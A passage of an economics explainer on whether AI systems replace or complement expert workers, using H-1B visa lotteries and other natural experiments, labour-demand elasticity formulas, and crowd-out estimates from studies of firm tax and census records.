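# Do AI systems replace or complement expert workers? Natural experiments borrowed from the study of skilled immigration

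## The question and the comparison with skilled immigration

Labour economists have long studied how new ways of producing something affect the pay and jobs of the people who produced it before. Artificial intelligence raises this question for expert workers, such as programmers, financial analysts, lawyers and doctors, whose work requires long training. AI systems can now do part of that work, such as writing code, drafting contracts or reading medical scans. A firm that buys such a system may need fewer experts, because the system does some of their work. Or it may need more, because each expert gets more done, which makes the service cheaper and leads customers to order more of it. Economists call AI a substitute for a kind of worker if its greater availability lowers demand for them, and a complement if it raises demand.

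Automation can complement workers in an occupation at one time and replace them at another. *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, gives the example of bank tellers. As cash machines spread through American banks in the 1970s and 1980s, banks opened more branches and employed more tellers, who now spent their time explaining financial services instead of counting out notes. When banking later moved online, teller employment fell. No one could have predicted from a list of the tasks a machine can do whether employment would rise or fall, or when.

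Economists studying skilled immigration faced the same question before AI. A foreign engineer may take a job that a native engineer would have held, or may make a team more productive and so lead the firm to hire more natives. To find out which happens, researchers used natural experiments, which are events outside the control of the people affected that divide them into groups much as an experimenter would.

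### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

The obvious way to learn what AI does to employment is to compare firms that use it with firms that do not. Lebastard and Sondermann (2026) did this for about 5,000 euro-area firms in *Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the European Central Bank's blog. Two-thirds of the firms reported that their employees used AI. Users and non-users did not differ significantly in whether they were adding or cutting staff, but intensive users were about 4 per cent more likely to be hiring. Firms that used AI to cut labour costs hired less and laid off more, though only 15 per cent of users gave that reason.

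The 4 per cent may not be due to AI, because a large new contract may lead a firm both to buy AI subscriptions and to hire staff. Lebastard and Sondermann allowed for this as far as survey data permit, by comparing firms of similar size, age, sector, profitability and outlook. They also compared firms with the same change in turnover. But if AI lets a firm sell more, and the firm hires because it sells more, holding turnover constant removes part of AI's effect on hiring.

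The early business users of AI are not typical firms. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) links OpenAI's business accounts to the financial reports of US public companies. Companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot for large organisations, were larger and more valuable than those that had not, and spent more heavily on research. Some of the non-buyers may have used AI from another supplier, so they cannot be assumed to be firms without AI. Small firms are much less likely to use AI at all. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in some business function around the end of 2025, and that these firms accounted for 32 per cent of employment.

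Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, matched the card and bill payments of 21,559 US firms to workforce records. The firms that spent most on AI per employee had about 10 per cent more staff over the two years after they began buying it. But adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing before they paid for any AI. Some of the later growth would presumably have happened anyway, and we cannot tell how much from the raw gap between adopters and other firms.

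Firms that hire skilled foreigners stand out in the same way. Doran, Gelber and Isen (2021), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, found in the tax records of all US firms that those that had ever employed a worker on the main skilled visa were bigger, added more staff each year, patented more, earned higher profits and paid higher salaries. Using several other methods, they concluded that these firms do better because they differ in other respects, rather than because they hired skilled foreigners. Comparisons between regions have the same problem, since immigrants tend to move to places where jobs are plentiful and wages are rising. Dustmann and Schönberg (2025), in *Linking Empirical Evidence to Theory*, a survey of research on immigration and labour markets, point out that this makes immigration look better for native workers than it is.

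### The H-1B visa and its lottery

The skilled visa in question is the H-1B, which Congress created in its present form in 1990. It lets a US employer temporarily hire a foreigner for a "specialty occupation", one that requires highly specialised knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree in the field. The employer applies on behalf of a named worker and must promise to pay at least what it pays similar staff or the prevailing local wage, whichever is higher. The visa lasts three years, and the employer can seek to renew it.

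Congress caps new visas at 65,000 a year, with a further 20,000 for people who hold a master's or higher degree from a US institution. Universities and non-profit or government research organisations are exempt.

The cap produced a lottery more or less by accident. In the mid-2000s the immigration agency, US Citizenship and Immigration Services, accepted petitions in the order they arrived until the visas ran out. On the last day it had more petitions than places left, so it drew lots among the petitions that had arrived that day. For the ordinary visas of fiscal year 2006, that day was 10 August 2005. Nobody could have known the date beforehand, and the agency had not announced a lottery, so firms could not improve their chances by filing extra petitions. As Doran and colleagues explain, some firms got their foreign expert, while others that had filed for the same reason on the same day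 did not. Two years later, 123,480 petitions for 85,000 places arrived within two days, and all of them went into the draw. The Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on U.S. Labor Markets* (2025) rates comparisons between lottery winners and losers as the best evidence available on how the programme affects firms that apply, because comparing users with non-users mostly reflects the peculiarities of a few very large technology and staffing companies.

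The H-1B lottery no longer gives every candidate the same odds. Under the Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), a rule in force since February 2026, a candidate enters the pool between one and four times, depending on how high the offered wage is for the occupation and area. The National Law Review's *Weighted Odds* (2026) describes the selection for fiscal year 2027 as the first to run entirely on this basis. Chance still decides among candidates at the same wage level, so researchers can compare winners and losers within a level, but pooling the levels would mix the effect of the visa with the effect of being a firm that pays well. A $100,000 fee now also deters some applicants. Pavithran (2026), in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*, reported that the president had extended it while courts were still hearing challenges.

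The precedent matters for AI because skilled immigrants and AI systems that do skilled work both add to the supply of expert labour without any native having spent years in training. In both cases, a firm decides how much of that labour to use and whether to keep, drop or add native experts. The occupations also overlap, since most H-1B petitions from firms in the lottery years were for "systems analysis and programming". The comparison is imperfect because, unlike an immigrant worker, one AI system can serve thousands of firms at once and has no salary to spend.

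### The vocabulary of natural experiments

Suppose that 200 law firms order a new AI tool for drafting contracts. The vendor can serve only 100 this year and draws the names from a hat. It does this only to be fair, but the draw creates a natural experiment. The draw is also an access shock, which is a change in who can use an input, caused by something other than the choices of those affected.

A comparison group is used to estimate what would have happened to those who got the tool if they had not. Here it is the 100 firms that lost the draw. They wanted the tool as much as the winners did and were, on average, just as large and busy. Law firms that never ordered the tool would make a poor comparison group, for the same reasons that non-users of AI do.

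Often there is no lottery, but an event affects one place or group and not another. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in the affected group with the change in the unaffected one. Suppose a public insurer in the north of a country starts paying for AI that reads X-rays, and the insurer in the south does not. Northern hospitals employed 200 radiologists before the change and 210 two years after it, while southern hospitals went from 300 to 330. Employment grew by 5 per cent in the north and 10 per cent in the south, a shortfall of five percentage points, whereas looking at the north alone would suggest that AI had added ten jobs. The two regions need not start with the same number of radiologists, but the method assumes that, without the AI, the north would also have grown by 10 per cent. No data can confirm that directly, although similar growth in earlier years makes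 it more believable.

David Card's 1990 study of Miami was among the first to use this approach. In 1980, events in Cuba led to the Mariel boatlift, which brought thousands of people to the city and enlarged its labour force by about 7 per cent. Card compared Miami's wages and employment with those of other cities with many immigrants, such as Los Angeles. The comparison is credible because the Cubans had not come for Miami's job market.

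A year after the draw, the law firms that won access to the software employ 19.4 lawyers on average, and the firms that lost employ 20. The difference of −0.6 is the effect of being offered access, which economists call the intention-to-treat effect. The winners' average includes firms that never opened the software. Dropping those firms would be a mistake, because they probably differ from the firms that used it, and the comparison would no longer be between randomly chosen groups.

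Take-up, or the first stage, is the difference in the rate of actual use between people given access and people not given it. Suppose 80 of the 100 winners use the tool and 20 of the 100 losers use a similar one from elsewhere. Take-up is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The offer changed behaviour in only 60 firms out of every 100. If it did nothing to the other 40, the whole average difference of −0.6 must come from those 60, and each of them has lost more than the average suggests:

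effect on those who take it up = effect of being offered access ÷ take-up = −0.6 ÷ 0.6 = −1

So the tool eliminates one lawyer's job per firm among firms that use it because they won the draw. The division is valid only if winning affects employment only through use of the tool, and if no firm refuses the tool because it won. The estimate applies only to firms that use the tool because of the offer, not to the 20 in 100 that would have found a similar tool anyway or the 20 in 100 that would not use it in any case.

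The correction for take-up is small in the visa lotteries. Doran and colleagues found that one extra lottery win raised a firm's approved visas by 0.88 to 0.89, so the effect per visa is about an eighth larger than the effect per win. If take-up were 0.1, dividing by it would multiply any error in the measured effect by ten.

### Four meanings of "effect"

Even a perfect experiment can only tell us about the groups it compares, and "the effect of AI on lawyers" can mean at least four things. In an invented city with 1,000 lawyers, half work in firms that buy an AI tool and half in firms that do not. Over two years, 50 lawyers retire. Without the tool, firms would have replaced them with graduates and pay would have stayed the same. Instead, firms hire no graduates. Another 45 lawyers move from firms without the tool to firms with it, which leaves 520 lawyers in firms with the tool and 430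 in firms without it.

| Effect on | What to look at | Result in the invented city |
|---|---|---|
| An incumbent worker | Lawyers employed at the start | Nobody loses a job; pay falls by 1 per cent |
| A firm's headcount | Lawyers at the firms that bought the tool | Up by 4 per cent |
| An occupation | All lawyers in the city | Employment down by 5 per cent, pay down by 1 per cent |
| Experts relative to other workers | Lawyers' pay against other workers' pay, which rises by 2 per cent | Down by about 3 per cent |

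All four results are correct. Comparing the two kinds of firm would show 90 more lawyers at the firms using the tool, even though the city has lost 50 lawyers' jobs. The comparison is misleading because of a spillover, an effect on firms outside the treated group. The firms without the tool lost staff to the firms with it, so they no longer show what would have happened without the tool.

The effect on an occupation can differ from the effect on the people already working in it. Dustmann and Schönberg report on an influx of foreign workers into the German districts along the Czech border after the fall of the Iron Curtain. A rise of one percentage point in the immigrants' share of employment lowered native employment in the area by 0.87 per cent after three years. Few natives who already had jobs there lost them, and local employers mostly hired fewer new people instead. Average native wages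 in the area barely moved, but the wages of natives who stayed in work there fell by 0.24 per cent over five years. The average held up because the people still in work were, on the whole, more productive. If AI affects experts in the same way, the main losers will be graduates who never get a first job, and a study that follows today's employees will miss them.

Headcount at a single firm has a different limitation. Dustmann and Schönberg note that in a competitive labour market, one firm winning a lottery does not change the going wage, because the firm is too small a part of the market. A lottery among firms may therefore show no effect on pay even if giving the same input to every firm would lower pay. The lottery does measure how winning affects the firm's other jobs, although the two main studies of the H-1B lotteries disagree about that effect.

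Relative effects are often the easiest to estimate, because every economy has several kinds of worker to compare, but they are the hardest to translate into changes in anyone's living standard. Lawyers' pay can fall relative to nurses' while both groups grow richer. To get from relative pay to the total change in pay, researchers have to assume how firms adjust everything else, and those assumptions can decide the result. Dustmann and Schönberg trace one well-known disagreement to such assumptions. George Borjas calculated that immigration between 1980 and 2000 lowered American natives' wages by 3.2 per cent, assuming that immigrants and natives with equal schooling and experience are interchangeable and that the stock of capital is fixed. Gianmarco Ottaviano and Giovanni Peri found small gains for 1990 to 2006, allowing the two groups to differ and investment to catch up.

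## How a new input raises or lowers the demand for experts

Borjas made different assumptions from Ottaviano and Peri about how easily a firm can replace one input with another and how much production grows when an input becomes more plentiful. These two factors also determine how AI affects experts. The theory of labour demand combines them in a short formula that economists first worked out for machines and wages.

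### Cheaper AI

A firm that sells tax advice might produce it with two inputs, experts (L) and AI services (A). It pays its experts a wage w and buys AI services at a price r, and it is too small to influence either. It has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles its output. Angrist (2017), in *Notes on Labor Demand*, divides such a firm's decision into finding the cheapest way to produce a given amount and choosing how much to produce. Cheaper AI changes both parts of the decision.

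Suppose first that the firm goes on producing the same amount of advice. When AI becomes cheaper, the firm uses more of it and fewer experts. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly it does so: if AI's price falls by 1 per cent and wages stay put, the ratio of AI to experts rises by σ per cent. Output stays the same only if the extra AI exactly makes up for the missing experts. For small changes, each input contributes to output in proportion to its share of the firm's costs, so the condition is

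s_L × (% change in L) + s_A × (% change in A) = 0

where s_L and s_A are the cost shares of experts and AI, which add up to one. Solving the two conditions together shows that the number of experts falls by s_A × σ per cent. AI's cost share matters because a firm that spends little on AI replaces few experts even when it increases its use of AI by a large percentage.

But the firm will not go on producing the same amount. A 1 per cent fall in AI's price lowers the cost of a unit of advice by s_A per cent. If the firm cuts its own price to match, it sells s_A × η per cent more, where η is the product demand elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when the price of the product falls by 1 per cent. To produce more, the firm needs more of both inputs, so the number of experts rises by s_A × η per cent. Economists call this the scale effect. Adding the two effects gives

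d ln L / d ln r = s_A(σ − η)

The left-hand side is the percentage change in the number of experts employed when AI's price rises by 1 per cent, so a positive value means that cheaper AI reduces expert employment. Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, gives the equivalent formula for labour and capital, and calls the group of results it belongs to "the most important in the theory of labor demand". The cost share affects only the size of the effect. AI is a substitute for experts if σ is greater than η, and a complement if σ is less than η.

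Suppose the firm spends $9 million a year on 100 experts and $1 million on AI, so that s_A is 0.1, and suppose σ is 3. If the price of AI falls by 10 per cent, the firm's costs fall by $100,000, or 1 per cent, and it could produce last year's output with 97 experts. Whether it ends up with more or fewer than 100 depends on how much more its customers buy if it lowers its prices.

| Effect of a 10 per cent fall in AI's price | If η = 1.5 | If η = 4 |
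|---|---|---|
| Experts needed for the old output | −3% | −3% |
| Sales | +1.5% | +4% |
| Experts employed | −1.5% | +1% |
| Output per expert | +3% | +3% |

The formula is accurate only for small price changes, and a large fall has a more than proportionate effect. If AI's price halves while σ and η stay the same, AI's share of costs grows from 10 to about 31 per cent, because the firm buys so much more of it. Employment then falls by about 18 per cent if η is 1.5 and rises by about 14 per cent if η is 4. Multiplying the small-change effects by five would give a fall of only 7.5 per cent and a rise of only 5 per cent. η can also change. Once customers have nearly all the tax advice they want, a lower price brings in little new business, so further price falls start to remove jobs where they would once have added them.

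The scale effect also depends on the firm passing its savings on to customers. A firm that keeps its old price sells no more than before, so only the loss of s_A × σ remains. η is also larger for one firm than for its whole industry, because some of the customers a firm gains by cutting its price come from its rivals. The formula describes the long run, since Hamermesh leaves out the cost and delay of adjusting a workforce. A researcher who looks at a firm a few months after it gets AI may therefore see only part of the effect.

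If a firm used only AI and experts, cheaper AI could raise the number of experts it employs only by raising its output. Real firms have more inputs, so cheaper AI may raise the demand for some kinds of worker even when output does not change. For example, a firm that replaces clerks with AI may produce the same amount with fewer clerks and more accountants. Hamermesh's survey found that cheaper physical capital, such as machines, raised the demand for skilled workers at a given output. AI may not have the same effect, because it can perform many of the tasks that skilled workers kept when earlier machines arrived.

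### When the input is rationed

A visa quota does not change the price of foreign workers. Firms would like to hire more of them at the going wage, and the quota stops them. The question is therefore what happens to native employment (L) when a firm may employ more visa workers (M). The answer is

d ln L / d ln M = s_M(η − σ) / (s_M η + s_L σ)

where s_M and s_L are the shares of visa workers and natives in costs. It follows from the earlier formula if we imagine the wage at which the firm would choose to employ exactly as many visa workers as the quota allows. Economists call this the shadow price of the input, and it is at least as high as the wage the firm actually pays. Being allowed to hire more visa workers has the same effect on the firm as a fall in this shadow price. By Hamermesh's formula for an input's response to its own price, each 1 per cent fall corresponds to a rise of s_M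 η + s_L σ per cent in the number of visa workers. The same fall changes native employment by s_M(η − σ) per cent, as with AI above. Dividing the second number by the first gives the formula, provided that we value visa workers at their shadow price when we calculate the shares.

The denominator is always positive, so the sign again depends only on whether η is greater than σ. *The Effect of Low-Skill Immigration Restrictions on US Firms and Workers* (Clemens and Lewis, 2022) derives an equivalent expression for firms in the lottery for the H-2B, the main US visa for low-skilled work outside agriculture.

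If a firm employs 90 natives and 10 equally valuable visa workers, winning one more visa raises M by 10 per cent. With σ at 3 and η at 1.5, native employment falls by 0.53 per cent, or about half a job. Crowd-out, the number of other workers the firm does without for each additional visa worker, is about one half. With η at 4 instead, the firm hires about 0.3 more natives.

Suppose that visa workers and natives are perfect substitutes and equally productive. As σ grows without limit, η drops out of the formula and crowd-out becomes exactly one for one. The last worker the firm hires is still a native at the market wage, so producing one more unit costs the same as before, and the firm has no reason to lower its price or produce more. If it can pay the visa worker less than a native, the difference goes to profit.

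Crowd-out can exceed one native per new worker if the new worker does more than one person's work. Doran and colleagues note that a visa holder may work longer or harder than others, perhaps in the hope of getting another visa or permanent residence. If one visa worker does as much as 1.2 natives and is otherwise a perfect substitute, the firm employs 1.2 fewer natives. One AI licence might do a tenth of an expert's work or the work of ten experts, so crowd-out per licence means little until we know how much a licence can do.

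Comparing η with σ also overstates the benefit to native workers when the firm needs other inputs that it cannot quickly increase. Clemens and Lewis allow for capital, which the firm can adjust, and for permanent skilled staff, whose number stays fixed for the season. With their values for these inputs and σ at 1.5, an additional visa raises native employment only if η is above about 5. The fixed staff limit how much more the firm can produce, which weakens the scale effect. Similar limits may apply to AI. A hospital that can read twice as many scans with AI will not treat twice as many patients if it has no more surgeons or beds.

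### Productivity, headcount and wages

Productivity gains from AI do not show that it complements workers, though people often take them as evidence that it does. In the example of the tax firm, output per expert rises by 3 per cent whether the firm cuts jobs or adds them. When AI's price falls by 1 per cent, output rises by s_A × η per cent and employment by s_A × (η − σ) per cent. Output per expert therefore rises by s_A × σ per cent, which does not depend on η. A firm that knows only how much more each expert produces cannot tell whether it will want more experts. If anything, a large gain is a bad sign for experts, because for a given share of AI in costs it means that σ is high, and customers must then respond more strongly to lower prices before experts benefit.

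Total output is also not enough to predict whether a firm will employ more or fewer experts. Clemens and Lewis show that a firm allowed to hire more visa workers never produces less or earns less revenue, but it may employ more or fewer native workers. Likewise, a trial may show that programmers finish more work per week with an AI assistant, but to predict employment we also need to know whether customers will pay for the extra software.

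The analysis so far assumes a fixed wage, which is reasonable for a single firm that hires from a large labour market. If AI lowers the firm's demand for experts, the firm employs fewer of them at the same pay. For an occupation as a whole, the number of workers may be fixed instead. New doctors need many years of training, and practising doctors rarely leave, so their number hardly changes in the short run. If AI lowers the demand for doctors, most of the adjustment has to come through lower pay. Hamermesh treats a fixed wage and fixed employment as opposite extremes.

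When the number of experts cannot change at all, the effect on their wage is

d ln w / d ln r = s_A(σ − η) / (s_A σ + s_L η)

The numerator is the effect AI would have on employment at a fixed wage. The denominator is the percentage by which employers would cut jobs if the wage rose by 1 per cent. In the tax example, a 10 per cent fall in AI's price lowers wages by about 0.9 per cent if η is 1.5 and raises them by about 0.3 per cent if η is 4. Most occupations lie between the extremes, so AI affects both jobs and pay. A researcher who counts only jobs in an occupation with few entrants might conclude that AI has not affected its members, even though their pay has dropped.

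If AI is a perfect substitute for a group of workers whose number is fixed, their wage falls in step with AI's price. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models a whole economy in which this happens. The workers whom AI can replace stay employed at lower pay, and many move to jobs in which AI does not compete with them. The wages of workers who neither build AI nor are replaced by it, such as nurses, rise in line with total output.

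### Tasks within a job

A single number such as σ leaves out important detail, because AI rarely replaces a whole expert at once. It takes over particular tasks, and the expert can spend the time saved on others. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) models a job as a bundle of tasks and separates three effects of AI on the demand for an occupation: direct replacement, the reallocation of effort to the remaining tasks, and the growth of the firm.

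Hampole and colleagues used the online CVs of employees who built AI systems at US companies to find out which tasks AI was doing. With a language model, they extracted about a million uses of AI from the CVs, such as forecasting fraud in car lending. They compared these with about 20,000 task descriptions in a US Department of Labor database and treated a task as exposed to a use of AI when the two descriptions were similar enough. Their analysis covers listed companies from 2014 to 2023. Where a company's AI uses matched a task more closely, the company later advertised less often for the skills that task requires. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure, a typical difference between tasks, reduced demand for those skills by about 2 per cent over five years. Hampole and colleagues conclude that AI replaced labour in these tasks.

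Whether the occupation then shrinks depends first on its average exposure, which measures how much of the work AI can do. In the model, greater average exposure cuts employment if the firm substitutes AI for labour within a task more readily than it expands its use of the occupation as that work becomes cheaper. This is the same comparison of σ with η, made within the firm.

The second effect depends on how unevenly exposure is spread across an occupation's tasks. A basic customer service chatbot affects most of what a customer service worker does, which leaves the worker few other tasks to shift to. Software that files expense reports takes over one task and frees time for the rest. For the same average exposure, demand for the occupation is higher when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. Telemarketers and sales managers, for example, had similar average exposure to AI that automates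 customer service. The sales managers' exposure was more concentrated, so the model implies smaller job losses for them.

Third, if AI makes a company more productive, the company sells more and may need more staff of every kind, including those in exposed occupations.

Firms do not adopt AI at random, so Hampole and colleagues looked for differences in adoption that did not reflect a firm's own prospects. They identified the universities where each firm had recruited between 2005 and 2009. Some of these universities later produced many AI specialists, which made AI cheaper to adopt for firms that already recruited there. The method assumes that a firm's old recruiting links affected its later growth only through AI. To test this, the researchers left out the 50 universities with the most graduates in AI jobs, the 50 firms with the most AI staff, and the high-tech industries. The results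 weakened only slightly.

A rise of one standard deviation in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5 per cent over five years. A similar rise in concentration increased it by about 7.5 per cent. One standard deviation more AI adoption added 6.8 percentage points to a firm's employment growth over five years. Direct replacement alone would have cut the best-paid occupations' share of employment by about 7 per cent, but with the effects of concentration and firm growth included, their share rose by about 3 per cent.

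These effects are relative because the method compares occupations with one another. It therefore misses anything AI did to all of them alike, and the gains and losses add up to zero by construction. Food preparation workers lost 4.6 per cent, largely because their employers rarely adopted AI and so grew more slowly than other firms. They might have lost ground in this comparison even if AI had removed no jobs. The data also mostly predate generative AI, which can do a much wider range of expert tasks than the forecasting and fraud detection systems of the 2010s. Newer evidence suggests that workers still reallocate their effort. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, find that since large language models arrived, US workers in jobs with high AI exposure and adoption have changed activities within their jobs noticeably more than other workers.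 Compared with others, they have also become less likely to find or change jobs, so changing activities within the job may not be enough to protect them.

The effect also depends on which tasks AI takes. Consider a radiologist who earns $1,200 a day and spends half the day reading scans and half typing reports. At 20 scans a day, each scan costs the hospital $60 of the radiologist's time. If AI types the reports, the radiologist is left with the work that still requires a medical degree, and can read 40 scans a day at $30 each. The hospital then needs more radiologists if it orders more than twice as many scans as before, and fewer if it orders less than that. If radiologists are hard to find, an increase in demand raises their pay instead.

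If AI reads the scans instead, only typing remains, and the hospital can hire someone without medical training to do that for perhaps $200 a day. More people may end up working with scans than before, if scans become cheap enough, but the radiologist's training no longer earns a higher wage. AI can have the same effect without fully automating a task. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) distinguish AI that automates a task from AI that speeds it up or simplifies it, and people with less training can do a simplified task. Experts therefore tend to gain when AI takes over the routine part of their work and demand for the rest grows enough, and to lose when it takes over the part that few others are qualified to do. The two exposure measures used by Hampole and colleagues record how much of a job AI can do, and how unevenly, but not how hard it would be to find someone else to do the remaining tasks,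 so two occupations with identical scores may fare quite differently.

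## What visa lotteries show about firms

In theory, a firm that gains another foreign expert may employ more natives or fewer, depending on whether η is greater than σ. Researchers seldom know either number, but they can use a visa lottery to measure the outcome directly, by comparing the later staff of firms that won with the later staff of firms that lost. Of two large studies that made this comparison for the H-1B lotteries, one found that winning firms employed fewer other workers, and the other found that they grew and kept their native staff.

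### How the draws worked

In fiscal years 2006 and 2007, the agency drew lots only among the petitions that arrived on the day the cap ran out, so chance decided only who got the last few visas. Ordinary visas and master's visas had separate caps, so the agency held four draws over the two years. In the draws for ordinary visas, it picked 4 per cent of petitions in 2006 and 98 per cent in 2007. In the draws for master's visas, it picked 17 per cent in 2006 and 55 per cent in 2007.

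The April 2007 draw covered all 123,480 petitions but only the 65,000 ordinary visas, because the 20,000 master's visas did not run out until the end of the month (Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers*, 2025). Each petition therefore had about a 53 per cent chance (65,000 ÷ 123,480). Doran and colleagues count 85,000 places in this draw, which includes the master's visas.

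Researchers cannot simply compare firms by the number of visas they won, because a firm that wants more foreign workers files more petitions and so wins more often. Doran and colleagues therefore subtract the number of visas a firm could expect:

chance wins = visas won − (share of petitions that won × petitions filed)

Suppose two firms each filed four petitions in the draw in which 55 per cent won, so each could expect 2.2 visas. If one firm won three and the other won one, their chance wins are +0.8 and −1.2. Both firms wanted the same number of workers, so the difference of two visas is due to luck.

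Luck matters much less to large employers, because the agency draws individual petitions, not firms. In April 2007 a firm with one petition had a roughly even chance of winning. A firm with 100 petitions would have won between 43 and 62 about 95 per cent of the time. About half of the employers in that draw filed a single petition, so the lotteries mostly show what happens at small firms.

### Crowd-out in the tax records

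Doran and colleagues linked the four last-day draws to the tax records of the 2,750 firms that took part. The average firm had almost 1,900 employees, but half had 31 or fewer. Because normal changes in staffing at a very large company hide the effect of one visa, the main estimates describe the median firm. Tax records give a firm's total staff but do not identify the visa holder, so Doran and colleagues subtracted one from the change in total staff to get the change in other workers.

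At firms with ten or fewer employees, one additional visa lottery win reduced the number of other workers by about 1.5 in the first year. The reduction was similar at firms with up to 30 employees, and slightly larger over three years. Doran and colleagues used four other methods to test whether the result held beyond firms that filed on the last day.

- A regression discontinuity compares firms that filed shortly before the cap ran out, most of which got their visas, with firms that filed on the day itself.
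- A "quasi-lottery" compares winners of the April 2007 draw with likely losers. The agency returned losing petitions without recording them, so Doran and colleagues had to infer who lost from an earlier form that employers file with the Department of Labor.
- A shift-share design compares firms that depended heavily on new H-1B workers in 2003 with firms that depended on them less, as the national cap changed.
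- A fixed-effects comparison sets each firm's staff in years when it gained many visa workers against its staff in years when it gained few.

The table gives the change in other workers for each additional visa, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Method | Firms with up to 10 employees | All firms |
|---|---|---|
| Last-day lotteries | −1.52 (−2.15 to −0.89) | −2.05 (−3.67 to −0.43) |
| Regression discontinuity | −1.46 (−2.38 to −0.54) | −29.89 (−82.04 to 22.25) |
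| April 2007 quasi-lottery | −0.78 (−0.83 to −0.73) | −0.64 (−1.42 to 0.14) |
| Shift-share | −1.24 (−1.41 to −1.08) | −1.29 (−1.41 to −1.17) |
| Fixed effects | −0.83 (−0.96 to −0.70) | −0.97 (−1.30 to −0.64) |

Every estimate is negative, but some are more trustworthy than others. The fixed-effects comparison involves no random draw, and it should understate crowd-out because a firm with a big new contract hires visa workers and other staff together. The very narrow interval for small firms in the quasi-lottery covers only sampling error. It doesn't allow for apparent losers who never entered the draw, and there may be many, because employers filed about 1.6 of the earlier forms for every petition.

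Doran and colleagues found almost no effect on patents. For firms with up to ten employees, a lottery win changed patenting by between −0.4 and +0.5 per cent. But these firms averaged only about 0.02 patents a year, so there was little patenting for a visa to change. Among firms that had patented before, the lottery estimate is too imprecise to be useful, though the quasi-lottery and fixed-effects estimates also show no increase.

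Some evidence suggests that winning firms saved on pay. Payroll per employee fell by about $4,900 a year at the smallest firms, and profits rose by about $11,500 at firms with up to 30 employees, although both confidence intervals nearly reach zero. Doran and colleagues interpret this as evidence that firms pay visa workers less than they would have paid other hires for the same effort. The jobs were also less specialised than employers' arguments for the visa might suggest. Petitions for workers in "systems analysis and programming" listed salaries closer to those of support technicians and system administrators than to those of software engineers.

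### Why crowd-out above one is hard to explain

If visa workers and natives are equally productive, the formula in the previous section cannot give crowd-out above one, however large σ is, so an estimate of 1.5 needs another explanation. One possibility, discussed in that section, is that visa holders work longer or harder than others. Doran and colleagues offer two more but doubt both. A full-time visa holder might replace several part-timers, but payroll per employee would then rise, and it fell. Visa workers might also have special skills that let the firm reorganise production and manage with fewer people, but that seems unlikely given salaries close to a support technician's.

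Sampling error is a simpler explanation. The lottery's confidence interval for small firms includes −1, so the result is compatible with one-for-one replacement. Only the shift-share estimates clearly exceed one, and they require stronger assumptions than the lottery estimates.

Subtracting a whole worker may also exaggerate crowd-out. If a losing firm employs the same engineer on a different visa, winning would have added nobody to its payroll, but after the subtraction it looks as if winning displaces one other worker. Doran and colleagues argue that this was uncommon. Few of the firms were multinationals, which can transfer staff from abroad on a different visa, and graduates of American universities could at that time stay on to work for only 12 months.

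Some of the workers displaced by visa holders were other foreigners, according to two rough indicators that Doran and colleagues used because tax data do not record who is an immigrant. The indicators were a person's latest recorded citizenship and whether the person had obtained a social security number late in life. The estimates rule out the loss of one native worker per visa, but the loss could still be a substantial fraction of that.

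### What the census records add

Mahajan and colleagues could see more of the workforce because they used US Census Bureau records that link workers to employers and give each worker's country of birth and education, though some of the education data are estimated. Their sample is also much larger, with about 20,000 firms that took part in the April 2007 draw and together employed 16 million people. The detailed worker records cover 25 states and about 13,500 of the firms.

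They too had to infer the losers from Department of Labor forms, but they first removed forms that were probably unrelated to the lottery. They kept only forms filed between 1 March and 3 April with suitable starting dates, and subtracted those for renewals and other petitions outside the draw. Then they dropped firms with very improbable results. For example, a firm with seven apparent petitions and no visa had less than a 1 per cent chance of losing them all, so it had probably filed fewer petitions than forms. They divided each firm's visas by its remaining forms to get a win rate, and used difference-in-differences to compare firms with high and low win rates before and after October 2007, when the new workers could start.

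The table shows how many additional workers a firm employed for each visa it won.

| Group | All firms | Up to 10 employees | 10 to 100 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.20 |
| Immigrant graduates | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Native graduates | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Workers without a degree | 0.44 | 0.37 | −0.01 |

For all firms, the interval for total staff runs from just below zero to 1.7, so growth is likely but not certain. The interval for native graduates is narrower, from −0.09 to 0.29, so a win reduced their employment at the firm by at most about a tenth of a job and may have increased it. Among firms with 100 or more employees, winning had no visible effect on total staff or native graduates, probably because large firms could find immigrant graduates in other ways.

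Winning firms were also 2.5 percentage points more likely to stay in business, and their revenue and payroll rose by more than 20 per cent relative to losing firms. Firms that already paid high wages grew most. A firm that won all its petitions expanded its staff by about 6 per cent if it paid average wages, and by about 17 per cent if its wages were a standard deviation above average. The high-paying firms also added native graduates, as expected when the scale effect is strong.

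### The effect per immigrant

A win added only about 0.3 immigrant graduates to a firm's staff, although Doran and colleagues found that it added almost 0.9 approved visas. Since take-up is so low when measured in people, it is tempting to divide by it, as in the example of the law firms:

0.1 native graduates ÷ 0.3 immigrant graduates ≈ 0.33

Each additional immigrant graduate would then lead the firm to employ a third of a native graduate more. Dividing the interval for native graduates by 0.3 gives a range from about −0.3 to 1, even if we treat the 0.3 as exact. A larger problem is that the calculation is valid only if winning the lottery affects natives solely through the number of immigrant graduates. Whether that holds depends on why a win adds 0.3 immigrant graduates and not 1, and Mahajan and colleagues give three possible reasons.

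Some lottery winners may never have arrived. In a later lottery, only about three-quarters of the selected applications led to an approved visa. When a worker never arrived, winning changed nothing at the firm, so it is right to divide the estimated effect of winning by the take-up rate.

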